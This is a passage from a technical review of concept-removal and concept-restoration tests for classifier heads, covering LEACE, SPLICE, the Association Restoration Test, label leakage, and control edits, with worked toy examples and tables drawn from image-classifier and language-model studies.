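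Stopping early didn't solve the problem. On an artificial task in which class and concept agreed 80 percent of the time, changing the concept in the text moved the classifier's probability by about 25 points at the round where accuracy began to drop. That was more than before the removal started.

One recommended check for any removal method is to apply it to a clean classifier, which it should leave unchanged. This is a good check, but a classifier trained on one value of a concept isn't guaranteed to be clean. Although it couldn't learn the correlation, it could still put some weight on the concept direction, because nothing in training prevented this.

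The newer erasers address only part of the criticism. They remove few directions, so they don't destroy the features round by round, and they don't treat the filter as the pattern. But they are still vulnerable to confounding. In the example above, applying LEACE to the pooled data changes the head's weights to (0.80, −2.54, 0). This vector is longer than the one after projection but has the same direction, so the head gives the same answers and the same accuracy, 63 percent.

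Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduce SPLICE, which removes the same direction as LEACE but tries to protect class information by keeping the covariance between the features and the class label unchanged. The choice between such methods generally affects the predictions of a fixed head, but Holstege et al. prove that it does not affect those of a new head fitted without a penalty on its weights.

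They demonstrated this on the last layer of several Llama language models by removing the gender stereotypes attached to professions while trying to keep factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, one unit of stereotype originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6. All three methods they compared reduced this factor to about 0.8, where 1 means no effect. One unit of factual gender originally multiplied the odds by 15.7. This factor fell to 5.9 with SAL, which is the same as mean projection for a yes-or-no concept, and to 12.1 with LEACE, but rose to 24.3 with SPLICE.

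SPLICE thus preserved the factual information but exaggerated its effect, a drawback in a test that should change only the concept. It also doesn't fix the confounded example, where it keeps the average class gap at 8 only by giving the rare pictures very large margins. The answers there are the same as with LEACE.

Estimating the concept direction within each class solves the problem. The direction is then (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to the head's weights, so removing it by projection, mean replacement or LEACE leaves every margin unchanged.

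### Missed effects and group-wise margins

A removal test can also miss a concept that the head uses. One cause is redundancy, where several features carry the same information. Suppose a concept raises both the second and the third feature by 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the second and 0.5 in the third. A probe will put 25 times as much weight on the second feature because it is less noisy. If the head's margin weights are (2, 0, 3), the concept moves the margin by 3, and projecting out the probe's weight vector reduces this only to 2.9. The difference of means, (0, 1, 1), weights both features equally, and projecting it out reduces the average effect to zero.

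Redundancy between different concepts is harder to deal with. Suppose a picture's margin is 4, with the background and a nearby object each contributing 3 and everything else contributing −2. Removing either concept lowers the margin to 1 and leaves the answer the same, while removing both lowers it to −2 and changes the answer. If the head is linear, the drop in margin after each single removal still shows that concept's contribution. But if a nonlinear head caps the combined contribution at 3, removing either concept alone doesn't change the margin, and the effect appears only after removing both.

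In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for the smallest sets of concepts whose joint removal changes a model's answer. For some pictures classified as "ship", one such set was "bay" and "countryside". The number of possible sets doubles with every added concept. To limit the computation each check needs, Canizales and colleagues assume that putting a concept back never moves the answer away from the original one. They report evidence for this in their models, but the assumption could fail for a shortcut that favours a different class.

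Changes in accuracy can also cancel across groups. Suppose the margin in the bird classifier is 2 × bird + 1 × background, plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. Removing the background lowers accuracy from 93 to 84 percent for birds on their usual background and raises it from 69 to 84 percent for the others. If 62 percent of the test pictures show birds on their usual background, overall accuracy is 84 percent both before and after the edit. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the head ignores the background.

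Margins for each group show the effect of removal clearly. They also help distinguish real use from collateral damage, as comparing them with the confounded example shows. The table gives the average margin in favour of the correct class before and after removal. A picture is matched if it has the usual concept value for its class.

| Case | Matched pictures | Mismatched pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The head uses the background | 3 → 2 | 1 → 2 |
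| The head ignores the concept, but the edit removes the pooled direction | 4 → 0.07 | 4 → 0.64 |

Removing a shortcut should lower the margins of matched pictures and raise those of mismatched ones. If both fall sharply, the edit has probably removed information about the class.

An average can also hide which classes depend on a property. Removing coarse parts of speech by mean projection lowered BERT's overall score by only 7 points. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues broke the results down by word type, the score fell 68 points for determiners such as "the" and 80 for conjunctions, but did not fall for verbs. Judging by the percentages, some types seem to have had only a handful of test words, but the differences are too large to ignore.

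### Erasing a cue and withdrawing its effect

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared erasing a concept from an image classifier's features with undoing its effect on the decision. They used Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the background and a nearby object are shortcuts for the type of car. They made a second version of each picture without the visual cue they were testing. They ran both versions through the network and, at one layer at a time, copied the second version's features into the first only at the positions the cue had covered.

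Copying at an early layer undid most of the cue's effect on the class score. In 86 to 93 percent of the pictures in which the cue initially mattered, copying beyond a certain depth undid no more than a fifth of the effect. That depth was typically about 60 percent of the way through the network, by which point the network had spread the cue's influence to other positions. Copying a wider area delayed this drop but did not prevent it. According to the paper's subtitle, classifiers keep using cues "after they are removed", meaning removed from their original positions inside the network.

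They then compared this copying with erasure, applying each method at the cue's positions in one layer chosen using validation data. They fitted the erasers on data balanced by class and cue, which avoids the confounding described above. The residual in the table is the distance between the edited prediction and the prediction for the cue-free picture, as a fraction of the distance before editing. Accuracies are in percent.

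| Edit | Probe accuracy for the cue | Residual | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on matched pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 1.00 | 61.8 | 98.2 |
| Mean replacement | 69.3 | 0.38 | 80.6 | 95.8 |
| INLP | 51.8 | 0.31 | 81.8 | 96.0 |
| LEACE | 50.9 | 0.28 | 82.6 | 96.2 |
| Copying from the cue-free picture | 55.2 | 0.19 | 84.2 | 96.6 |

All the edits raised worst-group accuracy and lowered accuracy on matched pictures, as we'd expect if the networks relied on the cues. LEACE made the cue practically unreadable to a linear probe on the network's final features, but the predictions were still 28 percent as far from the cue-free ones as before. Copying left the cue slightly more readable and yet brought the predictions closer to the cue-free ones. (Mean replacement here substitutes the average features of the training set, so it changes much more than one coordinate.)

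Wang and Lu attribute the residual after LEACE to cue information that has already mixed with other features or that a linear probe can't detect. That is plausible, but the residual also includes collateral damage, because any disturbance can move a prediction away from the cue-free one. The networks they tested normally end in a linear head, which takes the same final features as the probe. Since almost no cue information was linearly detectable in those features, the cue probably no longer shifted the margins by much on average. If so, the residual must have been mostly damage or effects that varied from picture to picture, such as an ocean raising the margin and a lake lowering it.

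UrbanCars has a second shortcut, so it can also be used to test redundancy. A module trained to reconstruct cue-free features made the second version of each picture unnecessary. Applying the module to the background alone raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7 to 68.1 percent, and applying it to the background and then the object raised accuracy to 80.1 percent. In 11.8 percent of cases, correcting one cue noticeably increased the influence of the other. An investigator who removes only the background may therefore underestimate how much the classifier depends on shortcuts.

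If each picture has a paired version without the cue, subtracting the fixed head's margin on that version from its margin on the original gives the cue's full effect in that picture. The investigator can compare this effect with the change in margin from erasing the concept direction. In the ocean and lake example, the paired differences would be large and opposite in sign, while erasing the average direction would barely change the margin.

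## Adding the direction back: the restoration test

Removing a concept direction shows how much a head currently depends on the concept. If training has weakened a shortcut, an investigator may also want to know how easily it could return. Lu and Ji measure this with the Association Restoration Test (ART), which strengthens what remains of the concept in the repaired network's features and runs the network's own head on the modified features.

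ART only amplifies variation that the repaired encoder still produces, so it needs no copy of the network from before the repair. *Suppression or Deletion* tested networks that had unlearned a whole class, and it took the missing feature values from the original network. Its edit could therefore supply information that the unlearned encoder no longer produced.

### The edit, step by step

The investigator needs pictures labelled with both class and concept. Lu and Ji held back part of the training data and used one portion of it to estimate the directions and the other to check them. They used the test set only for the final measurement.

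For each class c, they start from the class-conditional direction v_c and remove a fraction ρ of its component along the differences between the class averages:

u_c = (I − ρP)v_c, scaled to length 1

Here P projects onto the span of those differences. The correction is meant to keep class information out of the direction, and its default strength is ρ = 0.5.

They then apply a gate to exclude unreliable directions. On the checking pictures, they divide the gap between the two concept groups along u_c by the typical standard deviation within a group. A class passes if this ratio exceeds 0.5 and each group has at least 20 pictures. Anyone reporting ART results should also report which classes passed, since the others stay unedited.

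Finally, for a test picture whose true class is c, the edited features are

z′ = z + β [u_c · (z − μ_c)] u_c

where μ_c is the average of class c and β is the strength. The default, β = 2, triples the picture's distance from its class average along u_c.

In a linear head, this changes the margin of a over b by

β × [u_c · (z − μ_c)] × (w_a − w_b) · u_c

If u_c points exactly along the concept's gap, the edit multiplies the concept's average effect within the class by 1 + β, so a restoration result is hard to interpret without the value of β.

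The class average μ_c also affects the strength of the edit. Take the toy bird classifier (margin 2 × bird + 3 × background) after its background feature has shrunk to ±0.4. If half the held-back waterbirds are on each background, their average background is 0, and β = 2 triples the feature as before, so the margin of a waterbird in a forest falls to −1.6. But if 95 percent of them are on water, as in the training set, the average is 0.36. The forest bird's background feature then moves from −0.4 to −1.92 and its margin falls to −3.76, while the feature of a waterbird on water moves only from 0.4 to 0.48. If Lu and Ji's held-back pictures keep the training proportions, the edit barely moves matched pictures and moves mismatched ones almost twice as far as it would with balanced data.

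### The networks and the two measures

Lu and Ji applied ART to ResNet-50 networks trained on Waterbirds, on about a tenth of CelebA's training pictures, and on SpuCoDogs. In SpuCoDogs, the class is small or big dog and the concept is an indoor or outdoor setting. Each class has 10,000 matched and 500 mismatched training pictures. All results are averages over five random seeds.

One network was trained in the ordinary way and another on balanced groups from the start. Three others used established methods against shortcuts: Group DRO, DFR (the head replacement of Kirichenko and colleagues) and JTT (which trains a network, then trains again with more weight on the pictures it got wrong).

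The last four methods are adapted from machine unlearning. Unlearning methods usually take a set of examples to forget, but Lu and Ji gave these four an association loss instead, which penalises features that let a classifier predict the concept within a class.

- **A-NegGrad+** adapts NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the examples to forget while preserving performance on the rest. The association loss replaces the forgetting term.
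- **A-SCRUB** trains the network to imitate its earlier self on the main task while the association loss works against the concept.
- **A-SalUn** updates only the weights that most affect the association loss.
- **A-SSD** shrinks the weights that matter most to the association directions.

The first measure is worst-group accuracy. The second is the conflict shortcut rate (CSR), the share of mismatched pictures that the head assigns to the class that usually goes with their concept. In Waterbirds, the CSR is the share of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water that the head assigns to the class that matches their background.

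With two classes, the only wrong answer on a mismatched picture is the one that fits the shortcut, so CSR is the error rate on those pictures. Other damage to the features can therefore raise it too. At least one mismatched group has an error rate at least as high as the CSR, so worst-group accuracy can't exceed 100 minus the CSR.

### Results

The tables give percentages before and after the edit at β = 2. The first shows worst-group accuracy.

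| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8 → 4.5 | 36.7 → 13.9 | 33.4 → 2.0 |
| Balanced training | 50.3 → 47.3 | 80.6 → 77.9 | 77.4 → 75.2 |
| Group DRO | 64.0 → 55.3 | 82.6 → 58.9 | 85.6 → 74.8 |
| DFR | 81.3 → 72.1 | 81.7 → 57.2 | 86.0 → 74.6 |
| JTT | 30.3 → 23.2 | 78.5 → 51.7 | 83.0 → 71.6 |
| A-NegGrad+ | 38.9 → 10.7 | 81.8 → 46.1 | 70.6 → 34.4 |
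| A-SCRUB | 28.3 → 8.4 | 57.2 → 24.4 | 55.8 → 10.0 |
| A-SalUn | 20.6 → 7.8 | 82.8 → 53.9 | 68.0 → 23.6 |
| A-SSD | 36.8 → 16.7 | 81.1 → 33.3 | 64.6 → 43.6 |

The second shows CSR.

| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.2 → 89.1 | 13.6 → 30.8 | 65.7 → 97.7 |
| Balanced training | 17.3 → 10.3 | 15.3 → 25.1 | 13.2 → 3.2 |
| Group DRO | 26.0 → 43.6 | 16.6 → 28.9 | 12.3 → 8.0 |
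| DFR | 17.2 → 55.4 | 15.3 → 30.9 | 13.2 → 28.8 |
| JTT | 47.8 → 65.8 | 10.8 → 29.2 | 31.7 → 43.0 |
| A-NegGrad+ | 49.6 → 86.5 | 17.4 → 36.4 | 26.8 → 61.2 |
| A-SCRUB | 48.2 → 86.6 | 13.7 → 33.5 | 44.2 → 88.6 |
| A-SalUn | 34.3 → 73.7 | 16.7 → 34.4 | 29.6 → 69.9 |
| A-SSD | 32.8 → 75.4 | 18.3 → 39.7 | 31.8 → 52.3 |

The edit reduced worst-group accuracy least in the networks trained on balanced data, by at most 3 points. In the four networks treated with adapted unlearning methods, it fell by between 13 and 48 points. On CelebA, A-SSD and Group DRO had nearly the same accuracy before the edit, but A-SSD lost twice as much as Group DRO.

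The size of the drop is a poor way to rank networks that start low. The ordinary Waterbirds network lost only 7.3 points because it could lose at most 11.8. Lu and Ji count a drop of more than 15 points as substantial, so A-SalUn passes on Waterbirds with a drop of 12.8, even though its CSR rose from 34.3 to 73.7 percent.

The edit also may not have restored anything in some of these networks. On Waterbirds, A-NegGrad+, A-SCRUB and JTT started with CSRs of 48 to 50 percent, slightly below the ordinary network's 53.2, so the shortcut was still active in them. The edit raised A-NegGrad+'s CSR to 86.5 percent, far above the ordinary network's unedited rate. SpuCoDogs is a better example of restoration, because the four adapted methods had reduced CSR from 65.7 percent to between 27 and 44, and the edit raised it to between 52 and 89.

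On CelebA, CSR measures almost nothing about blond men, because they make up only 138 of the 7,300 mismatched training pictures. The rest are dark-haired women. If the test set is similarly uneven, a treatment could greatly improve accuracy on blond men while hardly changing CSR. This would explain why the ordinary network has a lower CSR than most of the treated ones but by far the lowest worst-group accuracy.

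Some of the reported figures contradict each other. On Waterbirds, DFR has a worst-group accuracy of 72.1 percent and a CSR of 55.4 after the edit, but with that CSR, worst-group accuracy can be at most 44.6 percent. JTT exceeds the corresponding limit on SpuCoDogs even before the edit, and DFR on SpuCoDogs and balanced training on CelebA exceed theirs by smaller amounts. The DFR result on Waterbirds matters most because, if its CSR is right, DFR lost at least 36.7 points instead of 9.2, which would be the largest drop on that dataset rather than one of the smallest.

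Lu and Ji also varied the strength. On CelebA, the average drop in worst-group accuracy rose from 4.2 points at β = 0.25 to 32.2 at β = 2. (Their averages match the individual results if JTT is left out.)

As on Waterbirds, probe accuracy would not have predicted the differences between networks. Within each class, a linear probe detected the concept with 77.6 percent accuracy in the ordinary CelebA network and 77.4 percent on average in the treated ones. On SpuCoDogs, the figures were 95.1 and 95.2 percent. This is a poor result for the adapted unlearning methods, whose association loss was designed to make the concept harder to detect. It also means the treated networks still contained a concept direction for ART to amplify.

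As controls, Lu and Ji repeated the edit with random directions and with directions estimated from shuffled concept labels. The average drop was at most 1.2 points for these controls, compared with 16.5 on Waterbirds, 32.2 on CelebA and 28.3 on SpuCoDogs for the concept directions. Random directions are a weak control here because the features vary little along a typical random direction, and ART multiplies the variation already present, so the edit is tiny.

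A more demanding comparison used the direction between the class averages, which lowered worst-group accuracy by 18.0, 24.0 and 28.0 points on the three datasets, about as much as ART did on two of them. But CSR changed by only 2.5, 1.5 and −1.0 points, whereas ART raised it by 35.5, 17.6 and 25.2. A drop in worst-group accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a restored shortcut unless CSR also rises.

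With more than two classes, an investigator can distinguish shortcut errors from other mistakes. Lu and Ji added date stamps to photographs of skin lesions in ISIC 2019, more often to melanomas, and tested every picture with and without a stamp. After the edit, worst-group accuracy fell by 31.8 points for DFR and 17.9 for A-SSD. For Group DRO and A-NegGrad+, the effect was mainly that more stamped pictures of other lesions were classified as melanoma, which is the error the shortcut should cause.

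### How the true label gets into the edit

ART chooses each test picture's direction by its true class, so the edit can add class information to the features. Suppose a head's margin weights for class A over class B are (2, 1, 0), and the concept direction is (0.5, 1, 0) in A and (−0.5, 1, 0) in B. Adding each picture's true-class direction raises the margin by 2 for pictures of A and by 0 for pictures of B. Adding the average of the two directions, (0, 1, 0), raises the margin by 1 for both classes.

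The first edit therefore moves the two classes 2 further apart, and the second adds no separation. If the concept really acts differently in the two classes, the first edit reproduces its effect accurately. But if the difference between the directions comes from sampling noise or another property of the pictures, the first edit has leaked the label.

Leakage can make a classifier look better or worse, depending on the sign of the edit. ART moves pictures with the concept one way and pictures without it the opposite way. Suppose the concept usually accompanies A, each class average lies midway between its two groups, and β = 2. Correct-class margins then fall by 2 for A's mismatched pictures, which lack the concept, and don't change for B's, which have it. With the class-free direction, both groups' margins would fall by 1.

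If all these margins start at 1.5 and the groups are equally large, the label-chosen edit makes the head misclassify every mismatched picture of A. Worst-group accuracy falls to 0 and CSR rises to 50 percent, while the class-free edit causes no errors. If the margins start at 0.5, the label-chosen edit has the same result, but the class-free edit makes the head misclassify both groups, and CSR rises to 100 percent. In this example, leakage through the direction can exaggerate the drop in worst-group accuracy but can bias CSR either way.

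ART also uses the label to choose which class average to subtract. With the training proportions of Waterbirds and β = 2, this shifts a mismatched bird by about 1.9 times the gap between the backgrounds, whereas an edit centred midway between them would shift it by exactly the gap. The larger shift biases both measures towards more restoration.

Lu and Ji's default design has both problems, but they also tested a version that chooses the direction using the head's predicted class. With this version, the average drops in worst-group accuracy shrank to 13.2 points on Waterbirds, 25.5 on CelebA and 18.5 on SpuCoDogs, and the CSR gains shrank to 23.0, 12.0 and 14.5. They take this as evidence that the effect doesn't depend entirely on knowing the true labels.

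That is correct, but the comparison can't measure how much the class-specific edit inflates the effect. Pictures that the head classifies correctly have the same predicted and true class, so they get the same edit in both versions. Both versions therefore create the same new errors. The effects are smaller when the predicted class determines the edit only because more of the pictures that the head already had wrong become right. A better check would use one direction, centred on one midpoint, for every picture.

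The ρ correction is the other safeguard. If the class averages in the example differ only in the first feature, ρ = 0.5 changes the directions to (0.25, 1, 0) and (−0.25, 1, 0), which move the margin by 1.5 and 0.5 before scaling. Setting ρ = 1 removes the leakage, so both directions move the margin by 1.

On CelebA, the average drop in worst-group accuracy was 38.7 points at ρ = 0, 32.2 at ρ = 0.5 and only 1.9 at ρ = 1. This could mean that nearly the whole effect was leakage, but it could also arise because a two-class head responds to only one direction, which training tends to align with the difference between the class averages. Gao and colleagues found that this alignment mostly survives unlearning for the classes a network keeps. Removing everything along the difference between the averages would then remove most of what the head can respond to, whether or not it uses the concept.

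The toy bird classifier shows how strong this effect can be. Before its background feature shrinks, the class averages in the training proportions are (1, 0.9) and (−1, −0.9). With ρ = 1, the head's sensitivity along the estimated background direction falls from 3 to about 0.9, even though the head uses the background. So the result at ρ = 1 can't separate leakage from real use.

A partial correction can create a margin effect that the original direction did not have. For example, the direction (1, −2, 0) is readout-null for margin weights (2, 1, 0). If the class averages differ only in the first feature, a correction with ρ = 0.5 changes the direction to (0.5, −2, 0), and adding that moves the margin by −1. The investigator should therefore also compute the margin effect of the uncorrected v_c.

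### What a positive result implies

A positive result shows that the head is still sensitive to the estimated direction and that the features still vary along it, but not that any unedited picture will trigger the shortcut. In the toy classifier, the edit moved a background value to −1.92, but the encoder produces only −0.4 and 0.4. An investigator can check how realistic an edit is by comparing the edited values with those of a large set of ordinary pictures, including ones with unusually strong scenery. The smallest β that changes an answer is more informative than the result at a fixed β. With balanced backgrounds, this smallest β is about 0.67 for the toy waterbird in a forest.

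ART also amplifies everything else that varies along u_c. A class can pass the gate with its concept groups only slightly more than half a standard deviation apart. With groups of equal size, the concept would then account for about 6 percent of the variance along that direction, and the edit would mostly amplify unrelated differences between pictures. If the head is sensitive to the direction, it will start to misclassify some pictures for reasons unrelated to the concept. Adding the same multiple of v_c to every picture with the concept would widen the gap between the groups without increasing this spread.

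An inaccurate direction can also produce an effect that the concept never had. Suppose the concept changes only the third feature, which a head with margin weights (2, 1, 0) does not use, and the estimated direction is wrongly (0, 1, 1)/√2. If a picture lies 1 above its class average in the third feature, ART with β = 2 adds (0, 1, 1), which raises the margin by 1. The margin rises because the picture's deviation in the third feature leads the edit to change the second feature, which the head uses.

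*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this problem for edits inside language models, where variation along a disconnected direction can activate a dormant one. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an example from that work in which editing one learned direction reduced the difference between two scores by 46.7 percent. Replacing the whole layer's activity caused no such reduction (−8 percent), so the direction's effect was much larger than the layer's. An edit can do this without moving features further than they normally move, so a realistic edit size does not rule out the problem.

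Restoration can also succeed in a network that never learned the association during the task. *Suppression or Deletion* retrained an image transformer from its general pretrained weights on CIFAR-10 without the bird class. The retrained network never answered "bird" on its own. When the investigators copied bird-related feature values from the original network and exaggerated the change tenfold, it recognised 95.7 to 99.6 percent of birds, depending on the layer edited. They attribute this to features inherited from pretraining. So a positive result alone can't show that unlearning left something behind, because a network retrained without the class may respond just as strongly.

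Lu and Ji's balanced networks are the corresponding check for ART, and they barely responded. This is good evidence that ART doesn't find a restorable shortcut in every network. But a weak response doesn't prove that the head ignores the concept, as the ocean and lake example showed.

### Retraining the head on restored features

Lu and Ji retrained the heads of the A-NegGrad+ networks for Waterbirds, CelebA and SpuCoDogs on ordinary and strengthened features. The table compares the heads, with values in percent.

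| Dataset and head | Worst-group accuracy, unedited | Worst-group accuracy, edited | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, old | 38.9 | 10.7 | 49.6 → 86.5 |
| Waterbirds, new | 52.8 | Above 52.8 | 28.5 → 23.3 |
| CelebA, old | 81.8 | 46.1 | 17.4 → 36.4 |
| CelebA, new | 50.6 | 71.1 | 12.3 → 6.1 |
| SpuCoDogs, old | 70.6 | 34.4 | 26.8 → 61.2 |
| SpuCoDogs, new | 79.2 | 74.8 | 20.6 → 24.8 |

The new heads resisted the edit on all three datasets, but on CelebA, worst-group accuracy on unedited pictures fell by 31.2 points while CSR improved. Dark-haired women probably dominate CSR, so the head may have improved slightly on them and become much worse on blond men.

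Lu and Ji suggest that training on edited features caused the fall. But retraining a head on unbalanced data could cause a similar fall without any edited features. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) reports such a fall for ResNet-18 networks on CelebA. A network trained with Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3 percent with its own head, but only 40.7 percent with a new head trained on the usual unbalanced data. That was almost the same as the 40.0 percent an ordinarily trained network reached with such a head. New heads trained on balanced groups reached roughly 79 to 84 percent. Lu and Ji did not include a control head retrained on the same pictures with no edited features, so their experiment can't rule out this explanation.

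Label leakage could also explain why the new heads did better on edited features than on unedited ones on Waterbirds and CelebA. In the toy example with the training proportions, the edit moves waterbirds on land to −1.92 but landbirds on land only to −0.48, so a new head could learn that an extreme land value indicates a waterbird. This would also help it on the test pictures when the edit uses their true labels. Lu and Ji interpret the new heads as decoupled from the shortcut, but testing them with edits based on predicted classes would show how much of their resistance depends on this leak.

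Repairing only the head leaves the shortcut in the features, where a new head can still use it. Deng, Lin and Yang therefore also changed the encoder, by penalising the distance between the average features of men and women within each hair-colour class. Adding this penalty to Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy with a new unbalanced head from 40.7 to 64.1 percent, and lowered a probe's accuracy for gender from 92.5 to 72.2 percent. The benefit mostly disappeared when they resumed ordinary training of the whole network. After 30 more passes through the data, worst-group accuracy was 44.4 percent with the penalty and 42.6 percent without it.

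### Learned corrections for a frozen classifier

Some systems restore useful information instead of a shortcut. In ClassReST, which Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Alignment*, developed for noisy, blurred, foggy or low-contrast pictures, a small network corrects the features of a ViT-B/16 after its third block. The remaining blocks and the classifier stay frozen. The correction is

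P′ = P + αR(P)

where P holds the features of the image patches, R is the trained network and α sets the strength. Bian and colleagues trained R on labelled pairs of clean and corrupted pictures. One part of the training loss rewards the correct class, and another rewards margins close to those of the clean picture. They fixed R and α before testing.

A separate procedure kept adapting the classifier to the incoming pictures, so they compared predictions with and without R at the same stages of adaptation. R raised accuracy by an average of 5.5 points. It corrected 2,274 of the 12,324 wrong predictions and made 745 correct ones wrong. In a separate test with corrections of equal length, accuracy was 65.0 percent with the learned correction, 63.3 percent when they shuffled it among the patches, 61.1 percent with a random correction, and 51.0 percent with the learned correction reversed. The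 benefit therefore depended on the correction's content, not only its size.

This is good evidence that the frozen classifier can make use of corrected features. It is much weaker evidence about any single linear direction, because R can compute a different correction for every picture and its training used the class labels. A two-class linear head shows how much freedom this gives. Let w be its margin weights and w_new those of any refitted head. Adding

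[(w_new − w) · z / (w · w)] w

to each picture's features changes the old head's margin from w · z to w_new · z. The correction always points along w, but its size depends on the picture, and this is enough to make the old head reproduce the new one's margins, apart from the constant. A learned correction can therefore succeed whenever a refitted head would. ART has much less freedom, since it measures and changes the features along the same direction and uses one strength for all pictures.

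A correction can also supply information that the damaged picture no longer contains. In *Feature Recovery for Object Understanding After Irreversible Fire Damage*, Tiwari, Stoica and colleagues (2026) trained a module to turn the features of burnt objects into those of the same objects before the fire. The detector's score improved by 30.8 percent relative to its original value when it received these features, without any change to the detector itself. They trained the module on pairs of features rather than the detector's labels, so it did not learn directly which answers to produce. But fire can destroy parts of an object, and the module has to fill these in from what it learned about other objects. Its success therefore can't show that the damaged features still contained everything the detector needed.

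## Controls that separate use from side effects of the edit

An edit may change a fixed head's output because the head uses the concept, because the edit is large, because another property changed along with the concept, or because of a bug. To tell these causes apart, the investigator runs control edits on the same pictures and compares the results.

It is best to write the plan before looking at any test results. The plan specifies the head, the two classes whose margin is measured, the concept, the method for estimating its direction, the edit strengths, and the smallest change in margin that would matter. Pictures used to estimate the direction are excluded from the test. An edit strength of 1 moves a picture's features by one gap.

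| Control edit | What it rules out | Result that counts against use |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Any disturbance of this size would do the same | They move the margin as much as the concept edit |
| Random directions with the features' covariance | Any ordinary difference between pictures would do the same | The same, but this is only weak evidence |
| Directions from shuffled concept labels | The estimation method produces the effect by itself | They often match the concept's effect |
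| Another concept's direction | The effect isn't specific to this concept | A concept unrelated to the class has the same effect |
| Readout-null direction (negative control) | A bug, or an effect of normalisation | None, but if a linear head's margin moves, the test is invalid |
| The head's own weights (positive control) | The test can't detect an effect | This edit works and the concept edit does nothing |

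### Random directions

For a linear head, the investigator can calculate the first control instead of running it. With d features, margin weights of length ‖w‖ and random edits of length L, the margin changes average zero and have a standard deviation of

L × ‖w‖ / √d

In ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional feature space, an edit along a random direction typically changes the margin by 2.2 percent of the most that an edit of that length can. A concept direction with a cosine of only 0.1 with the margin weights would change the margin more than nearly every random direction, so passing this control is weak evidence that the head uses the concept.

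*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes more realistic baselines, including the difference between two random points with the same covariance as real features and the difference between two real feature vectors. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) similarly moves features towards random points with the mean and covariance of real features.

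Random directions that match the features' covariance are a much stricter control. Suppose the margin weights have length 1, the features' variances add up to 100, and the margin has a standard deviation of 2 within a class. Random edits of length 1 then typically move the margin by about 0.2 if they match the covariance, compared with 0.022 if they don't. A concept direction with a cosine of 0.2 to the margin weights is therefore one standard deviation from zero under the matched control, compared with nine under the unmatched one. Failing the matched control shows only that the concept matters no more to the head than an ordinary feature difference of the same length, so the head may still use it. The covariance should come from pictures of one class, because otherwise the random directions include the difference between the classes.

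Random edits can also have effects in nonlinear models. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the language model OLMo by adding vectors to its features. At the two highest strengths, a random direction lowered the main outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points compared with no steering. The concept direction had clearly larger effects, but the experiment used only one random direction, so it can't show how much the effect varies between random directions.

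### Shuffled labels

One control is to shuffle the concept labels within each class and estimate the direction again with the same method. The shuffle is meant to remove the concept, but the new direction can still point along the concept direction, as *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found in the language model Qwen3-14B.

One experiment tested a direction meant to make the model less sycophantic, estimated from 128 pairs of examples. It compared this direction with 320 directions of each of three kinds, with strengths chosen so that all the edits disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts about equally. One kind, the shuffled directions, came from randomly choosing whether to reverse each pair's difference. The real direction's effect was 4.23.

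| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Number at or above the real effect | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Random within the eight directions of largest variation | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Shuffled | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

The real direction failed the shuffled-label test at the preset 1 percent level. But all four shuffled directions that beat it had cosines above 0.80 with it, so they were close copies of it rather than concept-free alternatives. Using more pairs wouldn't necessarily help, because the spread of the cosines depends mainly on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average difference.

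Rescaling makes this a problem. Shuffled differences mostly cancel, so the resulting vector is short, but stretching it to full length hides how short it was. In an extreme case, where the pairs differ only by a watermark, every stretched vector points along the watermark direction or exactly opposite to it, and about half have the same effect as the real direction.

For a linear head, the solution is to leave the shuffled vectors at their original length. The dot product of each vector with the margin weights is then the difference in average margin between two random groups of pictures. Comparing the concept's effect with many of these differences is a permutation test of whether the average margin differs between pictures with and without the concept.

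Controls of this kind also show when a probe that detects a concept well gives a poor direction for editing it. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) tested directions of equal length for suppressing tool use in Llama-3.1-70B. Average tool use was 0.235 with a difference-of-means direction, 1.235 with the weights of a probe that separated the two kinds of text perfectly, and 1.755 with the weights of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

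### Other concepts

A direction may have a larger effect than all random and shuffled directions and still not be specific to its concept. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five personality-like traits, and all of them mainly raised autonomy and lowered deference. Testing each vector only on its own trait could have made the vectors seem to control several separate traits. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) therefore counts an effect as specific only if it exceeds both the effect on another trait and the effect of random directions.

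In an image classifier, a good control concept is about equally common in both classes. For the CelebA hair-colour task, the investigator can use the attribute labels to find one. If editing the control direction changes the blond margin as much as editing the gender direction does, the result isn't specific to gender. The investigator should also report the cosine between the two directions, since the control direction may have a component along the gender direction.

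Another version of this control transfers feature values between examples that share the concept. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, copied the output of an attention head from time-addition prompts into time-subtraction prompts, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. Copying from prompts with the same computation as the target raised it by 1.34, so the copied features carried general information about the prompt, not the operation.

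### Negative and positive controls

For the negative control, the investigator takes the readout-null part of the concept direction and scales it up to the length of the full edit. A linear head's margins must stay the same to within rounding error. If they change, most likely either the code edited the wrong layer or a normalisation step comes after the edit. If a head with many classes has no direction that is null for all of them, the investigator can use one that is null for the pair of classes in question.

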